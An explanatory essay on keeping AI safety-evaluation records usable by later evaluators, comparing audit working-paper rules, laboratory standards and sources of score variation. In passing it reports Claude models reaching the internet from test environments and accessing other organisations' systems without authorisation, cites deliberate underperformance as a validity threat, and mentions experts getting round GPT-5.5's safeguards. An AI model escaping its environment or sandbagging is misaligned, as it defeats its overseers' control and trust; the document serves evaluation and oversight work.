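# Making AI evaluation records usable by a successor evaluator

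## What an evaluation record is and who needs to use it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Safety evaluations include these tests and others, such as tests of whether people can get round a model's safeguards. Developers (the companies that build the most capable models), government bodies and private firms all run these tests. The results inform decisions to release a model, restrict it or put stronger protections around it.

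An evaluation record is everything the testing team keeps from an evaluation: plans, settings, code, logs, scores, judgments and the reasoning that led to the conclusion. The published report is a small part of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observed that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Usually only the people who ran the test can fill those gaps. A team that later has to check or extend the work (the successor evaluator) depends on what the first team (the predecessor) wrote down and kept.

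### One test from task to conclusion

In an invented example, an evaluation team wants to know whether a new model, Model A, could break into a small company's network without human help. The team builds a simulated office network of three machines and hides a "flag", a random string of characters, in a file on the third for the model to find. The model starts on the first machine, where it must discover a weak password, use it to log in to the second, and from there exploit an unpatched program on the third. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, uses this capture-the-flag format extensively, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. One attraction of the format is that a computer can score the result by checking whether the model produced the right string.

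A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on a network. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, passes its commands to the machines, returns the results, keeps notes over a long session and retries after errors. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "agent harness" and distinguishes it from the "evaluation harness", which launches the runs, logs the steps and adds up the grades. The distinction matters because a score depends on both the model and the agent harness, so a strong model can score poorly if its agent harness is badly built.

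Before the measured runs, the team spends a week on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The team rewrites the prompts, adjusts the randomness of the model's output and adds a tool for scanning networks. It also obtains a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals anyway. The team does all this on practice networks, because tuning the prompts on the test itself would lead it to overestimate the model. The AI Security Institute keeps practice and test tasks separate for the same reason. The team then settles on the tested configuration, meaning the exact model version, settings, safeguards, harness, tools and budget, which here is 300 commands per attempt.

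The team then runs the task ten times because a model's behaviour varies between attempts. Each run produces a transcript, a step-by-step log of the model's outputs, its tool calls and, where available, its reasoning. The automatic score is three flags in ten runs.

Reading the transcripts changes that number. In one of the three successes, the model found the flag in a setup file that an engineer had forgotten to delete, and never reached the third machine. In one of the seven failures, the third machine had not started, so no model could have succeeded. The team is checking validity, meaning whether the score reflects the intended ability and not cheating, a refusal, a leaked answer, a broken task or deliberate underperformance. It drops both runs and reports two successes in eight, or 25%. Another team might have counted the shortcut as a failure and reported two in nine.

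Similar problems occur in real tests. Anthropic gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks. If the instructions did not specify where to save a script and the grader checked only one location, an agent could fail through no fault of its own. In another test, a Claude model "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

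The last step runs from the score to a conclusion. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can carry out such an intrusion "reliably". A promise of this kind sets a capability threshold. Whether 25% crosses it depends on what "reliably" means, and Anthropic describes two measures that pull in opposite directions. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts; the second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each has a 25% chance of success, then over ten attempts

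- pass@10 = 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%;
- pass^10 = 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

The first figure matters if an attacker can keep trying all night. The team judges that defenders would notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, so it uses the single-attempt rate and concludes that Model A is below the threshold. The conclusion depends more on that judgment than on any of the scores, and unless somebody writes it down, only the people who were in the meeting will know about it.

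### Reviewing, re-running and continuing

A successor may want to review the assessment, which means following and judging the work from the record alone. For the invented test, a reviewer needs all ten transcripts, including the two that the team dropped. The reviewer also needs the rule for dropping runs and the date the team adopted it, because a rule written after the scores came in deserves more suspicion. The record should also include the wording of the threshold, the argument about defenders and some proof that the task was solvable, such as a worked solution. The reviewer does not need access to Model A or a working copy of the network. Financial auditors already keep their records, or working papers, to a similar standard, which requires that a competent outsider with no earlier connection to the work be able to understand it from the papers. A reviewer cannot find out from the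 record whether a better prompt would have captured six flags.

To re-run the tests, the successor needs working materials as well as a written record: the images of the three machines, the harness code, the prompts, the settings, the command budget and the same version of Model A, which only the developer can supply. Nobody can rebuild the harness from a description such as "a standard agent with command-line access", though that may be enough for a reader. The successor also needs to know how many runs produced the old score. If a model captures the flag 30% of the time on average, luck alone will give it one or fewer flags, or five or more, in about three out of ten batches of ten runs. Five flags in the successor's batch would therefore be poor evidence that the predecessor made a mistake.

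Continuing an assessment means extending it to new models or later dates. Six months on, the developer has Model B, from the same family, and wants to know how much more capable it is. The successor now has a better harness, and Model B takes six flags out of ten with it. Some of that gain may come from the harness. To separate the harness's effect from the model's, the successor has to run Model B in the old harness or Model A in the new one, and so needs the old configuration in working order. Both models also need similar amounts of elicitation, since a week of prompt-tuning for one and an afternoon for the other would make the comparison unfair. But a successor who can run both models afresh has less need to reconstruct every old judgment about which runs to drop.

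A record can support one of these uses but not another. Full transcripts without the code allow only a review. Working code lets a successor reproduce the 25%, but without the argument about defenders, the successor won't know why 25% was low enough.

### Four aims for evaluations

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) set out four aims for evaluations of general-purpose AI, the term in European law for models that can do many kinds of task. They focused on the European Union and proposed a standing group of independent researchers to keep evaluation standards up to date.

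| Aim | Meaning | What the proposal asks evaluators to document or provide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method | Sample sizes, random seeds and statistical tests; settings of the test environment; evidence that the test material did not leak into training |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | How the test conditions resemble the real world and differ from it; for tests by human experts, how the team found and vetted them and what access they had |
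| Reproducibility | The same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results | Input data, seeds, code, outputs of steps that vary by chance, hardware and software environment, elicitation methods, analysis |
| Portability | Different institutions can run and assess the test on their own equipment | Software that works with any model or agent and takes little engineering to set up |

Nobody can reproduce an evaluation without a record of its data, code and conditions. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility may not suit every type of evaluation, but they want evaluators to justify its absence.

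The two kinds of validity depend less on records, because they are properties of the test, and good notes cannot fix a bad test. Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's safety testing of its Llama 3 model, which measured how readily the model complied with requests for harmful output but did not cover what happens after somebody removes the safeguards. Fine-tuning (a little extra training) can remove them cheaply. More careful notes would not have closed that gap, but they would have let a reviewer see it. Records can also help a reviewer see noise. The paper mentions that results on GPQA, a widely used set of science questions, varied noticeably across ten runs of the same test. A score reported without the number of runs hides that variation.

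Portability is mostly an engineering problem. A team could document every detail of the invented network and still leave a successor unable to start it, because the machine images run only on the predecessor's servers. Shared software helps. For example, the AI Security Institute writes its tests in Inspect, a framework it has released for anyone to use.

### When a second evaluator comes in

EU law provides for several evaluators. As Paskov and colleagues read the EU's AI Act, the developer must evaluate any general-purpose model that poses systemic risk (Article 55), and the EU's AI Office may run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The Office can also demand further information (Article 91) and can require safety measures or take a model off the market (Article 93). An expert appointed under Article 92 is a successor evaluator, and may start work long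 after the original tests. The United States has a voluntary counterpart. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished a framework for government reviews of advanced models, under an order that President Trump signed in June, and that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

A more common reason to rely on another evaluator's record is lack of time. Before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute described tight deadlines before a model's release as a key challenge. Its quickest tier of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The most thorough tier, with full red-teaming (experts probing the model by hand) and sometimes studies of human volunteers, could take several weeks. Red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once.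 A second evaluator with two weeks cannot repeat the most thorough testing and will have to review it instead. For a scenario that one expert tried once, the only evidence to review is the notes and transcript of that session.

Evaluators also return when there are new models or new versions. The AI Security Institute listed changes that could justify fresh tests after release, including new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, and better third-party agent software, which can make an unchanged model more capable. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit conclusion stays valid, in some respects, for only days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when those assumptions stop being true. Some retesting already follows a fixed schedule. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a new certification scheme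 for AI agents that includes quarterly tests.

People investigating accidents during tests also need evaluation records. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed their own testing incidents. Investigators have to establish what the model did, in what order, and which network settings allowed it. They need the transcript and the configuration, and a re-run is a poor substitute because the model may behave differently the second time.

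Changes of staff or contractor get less attention. The engineer who forgot to delete the setup file may change jobs and take the explanation for the dropped run with them. Or the developer may hire another firm to test Model B. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a departing firm owes its replacement anything.

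### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Such handovers may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Mascellino, the accord calls for internal controls over what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved.

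The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

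None of these dated commitments covers what an auditor must write down, how long to keep it or whom to give it to. The minimum standards due in January apply to the companies' own controls, not to the auditors' files. Desai objects that the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and stands to gain from stricter rules, but the objection is fair. It also matters to successors, because a firm that takes over in 2028 could inherit a full set of transcripts from one company's auditor and only a slide deck from another's. The companies and their auditors can still settle the matter in the contracts they sign this month. It will be harder to settle later, because transcripts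 that the first auditor has thrown away can't be recovered.

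## The standard auditors' working papers must meet

Since 2004, US financial auditors have had a detailed rule on what they must write down and keep. The White House accord has no such rule. The auditors' rule is *AS 1215*, and its latest amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes standards for the firms that audit public companies and inspects their work. Congress established the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

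### The experienced-auditor test

Paragraph .06A, the core of the rule, requires working papers to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the team's evidence, its conclusions, and the nature, timing, extent and results of its procedures. For example, if the team wrote to a company's customers to ask what they owed, the papers would record the letter (nature), the date of the balances (timing), the number of customers contacted (extent) and the replies (results). The auditor must also be able to tell who did the work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it and when.

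The word "experienced" sets a fairly modest bar. In an appendix to the original standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004), the board explained that an experienced auditor has a reasonable understanding of audit work and has studied the company's industry and the accounting and auditing problems that come with it. Some people who commented on the draft had argued that only an engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge of a job) with many years of experience could follow everything in a file, but the board disagreed. Its choice demands more of the person writing the file, because a file that only a veteran partner can understand fails the test.

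The test came from government auditing. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, already had a nearly identical rule for government audits, because its staff had long reviewed audits in which they had taken no part. Sarbanes-Oxley put private firms in the same position by giving the PCAOB's inspectors the job of reviewing their audits, and so the board borrowed the rule. It wrote the test mainly with inspectors in mind. But PCAOB also lists a successor auditor among the likely readers of a file, along with staff who are new to a continuing job and need last year's papers to plan this year's work. (A separate standard, AS 2610, governs what the old and new firms tell each other when a company changes auditor.)

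### What goes into the file

Auditors rarely check everything, so they have to record what they did check. For a sample of invoices, paragraph .10 lets them do this by naming the source and the selection rule. The standard's example is a sample from the sales journal for October to December that starts at invoice 452 and takes every 40th invoice after it. Anyone with the journal can work out that the auditor looked at invoices 452, 492, 532 and so on, although the file contains no copies of them. But the file must include copies or abstracts of significant contracts.

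Paragraph .08 requires the team to record any information it finds on a significant issue that contradicts its final conclusion, along with what the team did in response. Under paragraph .12, the file must show how the team resolved any disagreement about a final conclusion on a significant matter, and a member who still disagrees should record that. Auditors must also record anything that made a procedure especially difficult to carry out, and any results that forced a significant change of plan.

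A complete file can still be hard to read, so paragraph .13 requires auditors to identify every significant finding or issue in an "engagement completion document", where a reviewer can start. The document must either explain each one in full or refer to the papers that do.

Under paragraph .07, auditors deciding how much detail to record must consider how risky the item is, how much the evidence matters and how much judgment the work took. An estimate of a company's losses from bad debts, for example, needs more explanation than a count of its lorries. Auditors must also state any conclusion that a reader could not easily draw from the results.

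### Work that nobody wrote down

The board originally proposed a stricter rule, copied from California law. It would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that an auditor did not do any work missing from the papers, leaving the auditor to prove otherwise. According to PCAOB, commenters worried that courts and other regulators would treat the presumption as a rule of evidence in their own cases. Under the draft, an oral explanation alone would not have counted as proof. Commenters said that this would leave an auditor without papers no way to rebut the presumption, and that a professional standard should not determine how much weight a court gives a piece of evidence.

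The board dropped the phrase but conceded little else. Under paragraph .09, when a gap in the file suggests that a procedure may not have happened, the auditor must still show with "persuasive other evidence" that it did. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is never enough by itself. The board also changed "should" to "must" in the basic duty to document, so an auditor who did sound work but failed to record it has still broken the rule.

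The board distrusts oral accounts for practical reasons. Staff leave both the audit firm and the client, memories fade, and work is very hard to reconstruct months or years later. The board also said that auditors should not generally rely on a signed-off audit programme, a list of planned steps with initials beside each one, as the only proof that they carried out the steps.

### Complaints about volume and cost

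The other main complaint was that auditors would have to write down every conversation and passing thought, which would make the papers longer without improving them. The board answered that auditors must document their procedures, but need to record a conversation with the client's managers only when it matters to a particular procedure. Auditors also need not record interim conclusions, since early views often rest on incomplete information.

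Auditors can also discard some material, including superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking, duplicates and earlier copies with typing errors. They may not discard a document that contradicts the final conclusions. However, they can leave information out of the final file if it at first seemed to contradict a conclusion, but they then found that it was wrong or incomplete and resolved the matter satisfactorily.

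### Closing the file

The auditor must finish all procedures, and supervisors must finish their reviews, before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file. In 2024 the board shortened this limit from 45 days. Its reasons appear in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the board's rules. The old limit dated from a time when firms had to copy and collate paper. The board argued that a shorter one leaves less time for improper changes, makes omissions less likely and lets inspectors start sooner.

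One commenter replied that audits were growing more complex and staff harder to find. The board answered that an auditor should deal with complex matters before the report comes out, so they have no bearing on how long filing takes. Two investor groups wanted a limit of two days, which the board rejected because one computer failure could put a firm in breach. Smaller firms got an extra year to prepare, and their first 14-day deadlines for clients with calendar-year accounts will fall in early 2027.

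After the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it, but people can add to it if they give the date, their name and the reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years from the release of the report, the minimum under Sarbanes-Oxley. If the firm never issues a report, the seven years run from the end of the fieldwork, or from the day the job stopped if the auditor could not finish it.

### Counterparts for an AI evaluation

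Most of these rules apply to AI evaluation with little change. The right-hand column below uses the invented test of Model A, in which the team dropped two of ten runs, reported a success rate of 25% and judged it to be below the developer's threshold.

| Rule for auditors | Counterpart for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Enough detail for an experienced auditor who is new to the job (.06A) | Enough detail for someone who knows how people test models and has studied the risk in question, here network intrusion, but had no part in this evaluation |
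| Who did and reviewed the work, and when (.06, .06A) | Who built the network, ran the test, read the transcripts and decided which runs to drop; who checked each step; the dates |
| Identify the items tested (.10) | Task names and versions, the number of attempts, and the rule for choosing which transcripts a person read |
| Keep evidence that contradicts the conclusion (.08) | Any run, prompt or harness that gave a higher success rate, and what the team did about it |
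| Record disagreements (.12) | The objection of a team member who thought 25% was too high, and why the team overruled it |
| Completion document (.13) | A summary of every finding that could change the safety conclusion, with links to the transcripts, code and memos |
| Oral explanation alone is not proof (.09) | "We checked for leaked answers" counts only with a log, a script or a note from the time |
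| Assemble the file within 14 days (.15) | Finish tests and reviews before the report, then freeze the record by a fixed date |
| Keep the file for seven years, even without a report (.14) | A fixed retention period that also covers evaluations the team abandoned or never published |
| Add with date, name and reason; delete nothing (.16) | A corrected score sits beside the original, with the date, the name of the person who changed it and the reason |

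Some of the board's concessions on volume would do harm here, most clearly the exception for resolved contradictions. The run in which the model found the flag in a forgotten setup file looked like a success until the team examined it more closely and decided it was not. A successor most needs to check this kind of decision, yet an auditor could argue that the team had resolved the matter and could leave the run out of the file. Transcripts cost very little to store, so AI evaluators should keep every dropped run.

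The permission to discard preliminary work is also risky. During the week of elicitation, the team tried prompts that it later abandoned. An auditor could discard these as rough notes, but in an evaluation they are part of the evidence that the team tried hard enough, because a low score means little if the team tried only one prompt.

An auditor can record where to find an invoice instead of copying it because the invoice will read the same next year, provided the client keeps its books. Similarly, an evaluator who reads, for example, every 40th of 2,000 stored transcripts can record that selection rule to identify the ones they read. But someone still has to keep the transcripts, because running the task again would produce different ones, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

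The experienced reader is also harder to define in AI evaluation. Financial auditors share training, vocabulary and decades of standards, so they can write short notes that other auditors will understand. AI evaluators share much less. Two competent teams may mean different things by "agent", "attempt" or "success", so evaluators have to explain things in their records that an auditor could take for granted.

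### Understanding, reconstruction and repetition

AS 1215 requires that an outsider be able to understand the work. The outsider need only be able to repeat it in small ways, such as pulling the same invoices again, whereas laboratories work under stricter rules.

The main international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. The *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) from IECEx, which certifies equipment for use in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause. Clause 7.5.1 requires a laboratory's technical records to contain enough information for someone to repeat the work "under conditions as close as possible to the original". The records should also help a reader identify, if possible, what affected the result and its uncertainty. Staff must record observations, data and calculations when they make them, with the date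 and the names of those who did and checked the work. A separate clause requires records of the equipment, including software and firmware versions.

Clause 7.5.2 requires a laboratory that amends its data to keep both the original and the amended versions, and to record what changed, when, and who was responsible. The 2017 edition strengthened this requirement, according to *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), a guide from NATA, Australia's accreditation body for laboratories. The rule resembles the auditors' rule against deletion, but it applies as soon as the data is written down, whereas auditors can tidy their papers until the file closes.

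A repeated test may not give the same number, so the standard also requires laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. Model A succeeded in two of eight runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 65% at the 95% confidence level.

Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for safety studies of products such as drugs, food additives and chemicals, uses a third idea, reconstruction. The US version, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), is part of the Code of Federal Regulations and covers studies that support applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It defines raw data as the worksheets, notes and other records of original observations that are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". Reconstructing a study means working from the raw data to the reported result, without repeating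 the experiment, to see whether they agree.

This standard helps strangers rely on each other's work. NATA's *OECD Advisory Document on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Data Integrity* lists confidence that a study can be reconstructed among the things the GLP principles provide. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, maintains the international version of these principles. Under its *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981), countries that have signed up must accept each other's test data if the laboratory followed the principles and the OECD's test guidelines. A regulator in one country can therefore assess a chemical using tests done in another.

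The FDA's *Records and Reports* requires laboratories to keep most specimens as well as the paperwork, with exceptions such as wet samples of blood and urine. The nearest thing to a specimen in an AI evaluation is the model version itself, which the evaluator usually cannot keep because it belongs to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard for AI audits that is close to the laboratory standard. They want auditors to document their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasons for key judgments well enough that another auditor or an oversight body could reproduce the approach and verify the results. They also recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers fix their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If the team testing Model A had pre-registered its rule for dropping runs, readers would know that it hadn't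 written the rule to suit the score. Where appropriate, the record would also include the company's objections to draft findings and the auditor's replies.

Under the proposal, other auditors with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions, though their numbers need not be identical. This is a sensible aim for systems whose behaviour varies. To enforce it, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body modelled on the PCAOB could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access.

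The weak point is an exemption for evaluation techniques unique to one auditor. Firms have a fair reason to protect methods they paid to develop. But an unusual way of prompting a model, or an unusually good harness, may account for much of a score. A successor who cannot see the technique cannot tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the method. The exemption should only let a firm keep such a technique out of the report, and the firm should still preserve it in the record, where a successor can see it under a duty of confidence.

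### Which standard suits which use

The experienced-auditor test is the right starting point for a review, because the reviewer has to follow an argument and decide whether it holds. It should be combined with the laboratory idea of reconstruction, because a memo could clearly explain how the team got from ten runs to 25% and still contain a counting error. With the ten transcripts and the rule for dropping runs, the reviewer can recalculate the figure independently.

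To re-run an evaluation, a successor needs records that meet the repetition standard of ISO/IEC 17025, because a description of the harness can satisfy a reader and still omit the retry rule that produced one of the successes. The standard calls for conditions "as close as possible" to the original, so if the developer has withdrawn the exact version of Model A, the successor can use the nearest one available and say what differs.

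A successor who continues the assessment has to repeat old work and also depart from it. ISO/IEC 17025 has a rule for such departures, though it was written for laboratory methods. According to IECEx's checklist, a laboratory that changes a validated method must determine the effect of the change, and must validate the method again if the change undermines the original validation. A new harness is a change of method, so by this rule the successor should measure its effect on the score before comparing Model B with Model A. The successor also has to understand the old judgments. Someone who didn't know why the team chose the single-attempt rate might report Model B's chance of success over ten attempts, and the higher figure would look like a large gain in ability.

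Holding every test to all of these standards would take too much work. Evaluators can choose among them using the auditors' rule about detail, which ties the amount of documentation to the risk, the judgment involved and the weight of the evidence. Every evaluation that informs a release decision should meet the experienced-auditor test and allow a reader to reconstruct its scores. If a computer can run the test and the conclusion about a capability threshold depends on the result, evaluators should also record everything needed to repeat it. A red team can keep a full log and clear notes of a session, but nobody can truly repeat it, because the expert now knows what worked the first time.

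## Recording the tested model and the test conditions

To repeat a test, a successor needs the tested configuration in writing, and the model's name is only a small part of it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) puts this as a formula. An evaluation estimates

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B),

the expected success rate of a model M under a protocol π, such as one long attempt or several short ones. The other letters stand for the tasks (D), the information the model can see (I), the environment it works in (E), the harness (H) and the budget (B). A change in any of the seven can change A, so a score describes one configuration "rather than an intrinsic property of the model".

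### The model, its settings and its safeguards

One name can cover several versions of a model. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) two checkpoints, or saved versions, of its model Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to attack. It solved "The Last Ones", a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. If AISI had recorded only the model's name, a successor could not tell which checkpoint the scores came from. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies that the newer checkpoint was used.

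Evaluators usually reach a developer's model through an API, which sends requests to the provider's servers. The provider can point the same model name at a newer version, or keep the model and change the hardware or software that runs it, and the evaluator may not see either change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists new GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), driver versions and software libraries among the changes that can alter a model's numerical behaviour. Recording the provider and the date and time of every run at least lets the developer check its logs when a successor gets a different score. A developer can also withdraw a version, which rules out an exact re-run unless somebody has kept a copy.

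The record should contain the full system prompt, which is the standing instructions given to the model at the start of each session. It should also contain the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per call. Evaluators should record both the label and the token limit, because each company chooses its own labels. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, notes that some agent tools set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't see or correct. In that case the entry should read "unknown", so that a successor does not assume a default.

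Safeguards can change a score as much as the model does. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against leading US models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals. The public versions have them on, so a successor who repeated the test through an ordinary account could get more refusals and lower scores. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their tests on it, and they based its overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

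The version of the safeguards matters as well. AISI's experts found a way round all the safeguards they tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated them several times. The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the deployed system. AISI's finding therefore applies to the safeguards its experts attacked and provides little information about the ones the public received.

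### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request can produce different text even when every setting matches. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how freely the software chooses among them. Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where they should match because the software always takes the most probable token.

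Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the main cause of nondeterminism to other people's requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,230, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A server answers several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the server divides up long sums, and so the order of the additions. Another user's request can thus change the last digits of a token's probability. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this may change which one is more likely, and everything after that token can then differ.

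The lab tested this by sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix slowed the server down. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Evaluators who host a model themselves can switch this mode on, but those who use a developer's API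 depend on the developer to do so.

Hardware can also move the overall score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. With BF16, a compact number format common in AI, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and its answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change which token the model picks, because the two most likely tokens are often nearly tied. When the team switched to FP32, which keeps more digits, the variation on AIME almost disappeared.

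Yuan and colleagues recommend either running the model many times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. Other remedies add less overhead but solve only part of the problem. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes one that adds less than 4% to response time in small batches on one type of GPU. It reduces the differences between number formats but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

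The variation persists in agent tests, where a model takes many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

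A successor cannot expect to reproduce a transcript word for word, and should compare success rates over many runs. The record therefore has to give the number of runs and the result of each, along with the temperature and any random seed. If the evaluator hosted the model, the record should also give the type and number of GPUs, the batch size, the number format and the version of the serving software.

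### Memory, processors and time

Rounding differences push scores up or down roughly at random, but a shortage of memory tends to lower them. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) attributes the mismatch to how the two systems enforced the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed the recommended amount but shut a task down as soon as it went over, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it for a while.

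To measure how resource limits affect scores, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. From three times the recommended resources to no limit, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agents could use methods that needed more resources. On one statistics task, for example, some models started by installing a large set of standard software packages and, under tighter limits, ran out of memory before writing any code. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

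The effect of memory on scores varies by benchmark. When Anthropic gave agents five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, scores rose by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when it is busy, but did not measure the variation.

Evaluators should record both the resources guaranteed to each task and the resource level at which the system would stop the task, since Anthropic found that a single figure hides the difference between the two. They should also record time limits and the number of runs that ended in an infrastructure error. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the configurations match, and the same caution applies when comparing a successor's score with the original.

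### Tasks that change

Task environments usually come as container images, which are packaged copies of the software on a machine. Keeping an exact copy of the image is necessary but may not be enough. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine had broken because they relied on something on the internet that had since changed, although the images had not. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match their tests, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests checked for another. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness rose by 12.1% with the new version.

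Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what a successor has to redo. In a number such as 4.0.0, the first digit changes when the tasks or the agent's environment change, and old results then need a re-run. The second digit changes when only the scoring changes, so evaluators can regrade old runs. If only the third digit changes, they can reuse old results as they are. Version 4.0 got a new first digit because it removed eight of the tasks in 3.0, fixed 19 and reset the limits on time, memory and processing power.

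Evaluators may also run only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. A score of 70% on those 477 could mean a score of anywhere from about 67% to 71% on the full set. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and dropped the multiple-choice questions from one of them. They warn readers not to compare their scores directly with published ones. The record should list the tasks the team ran and the version of each.

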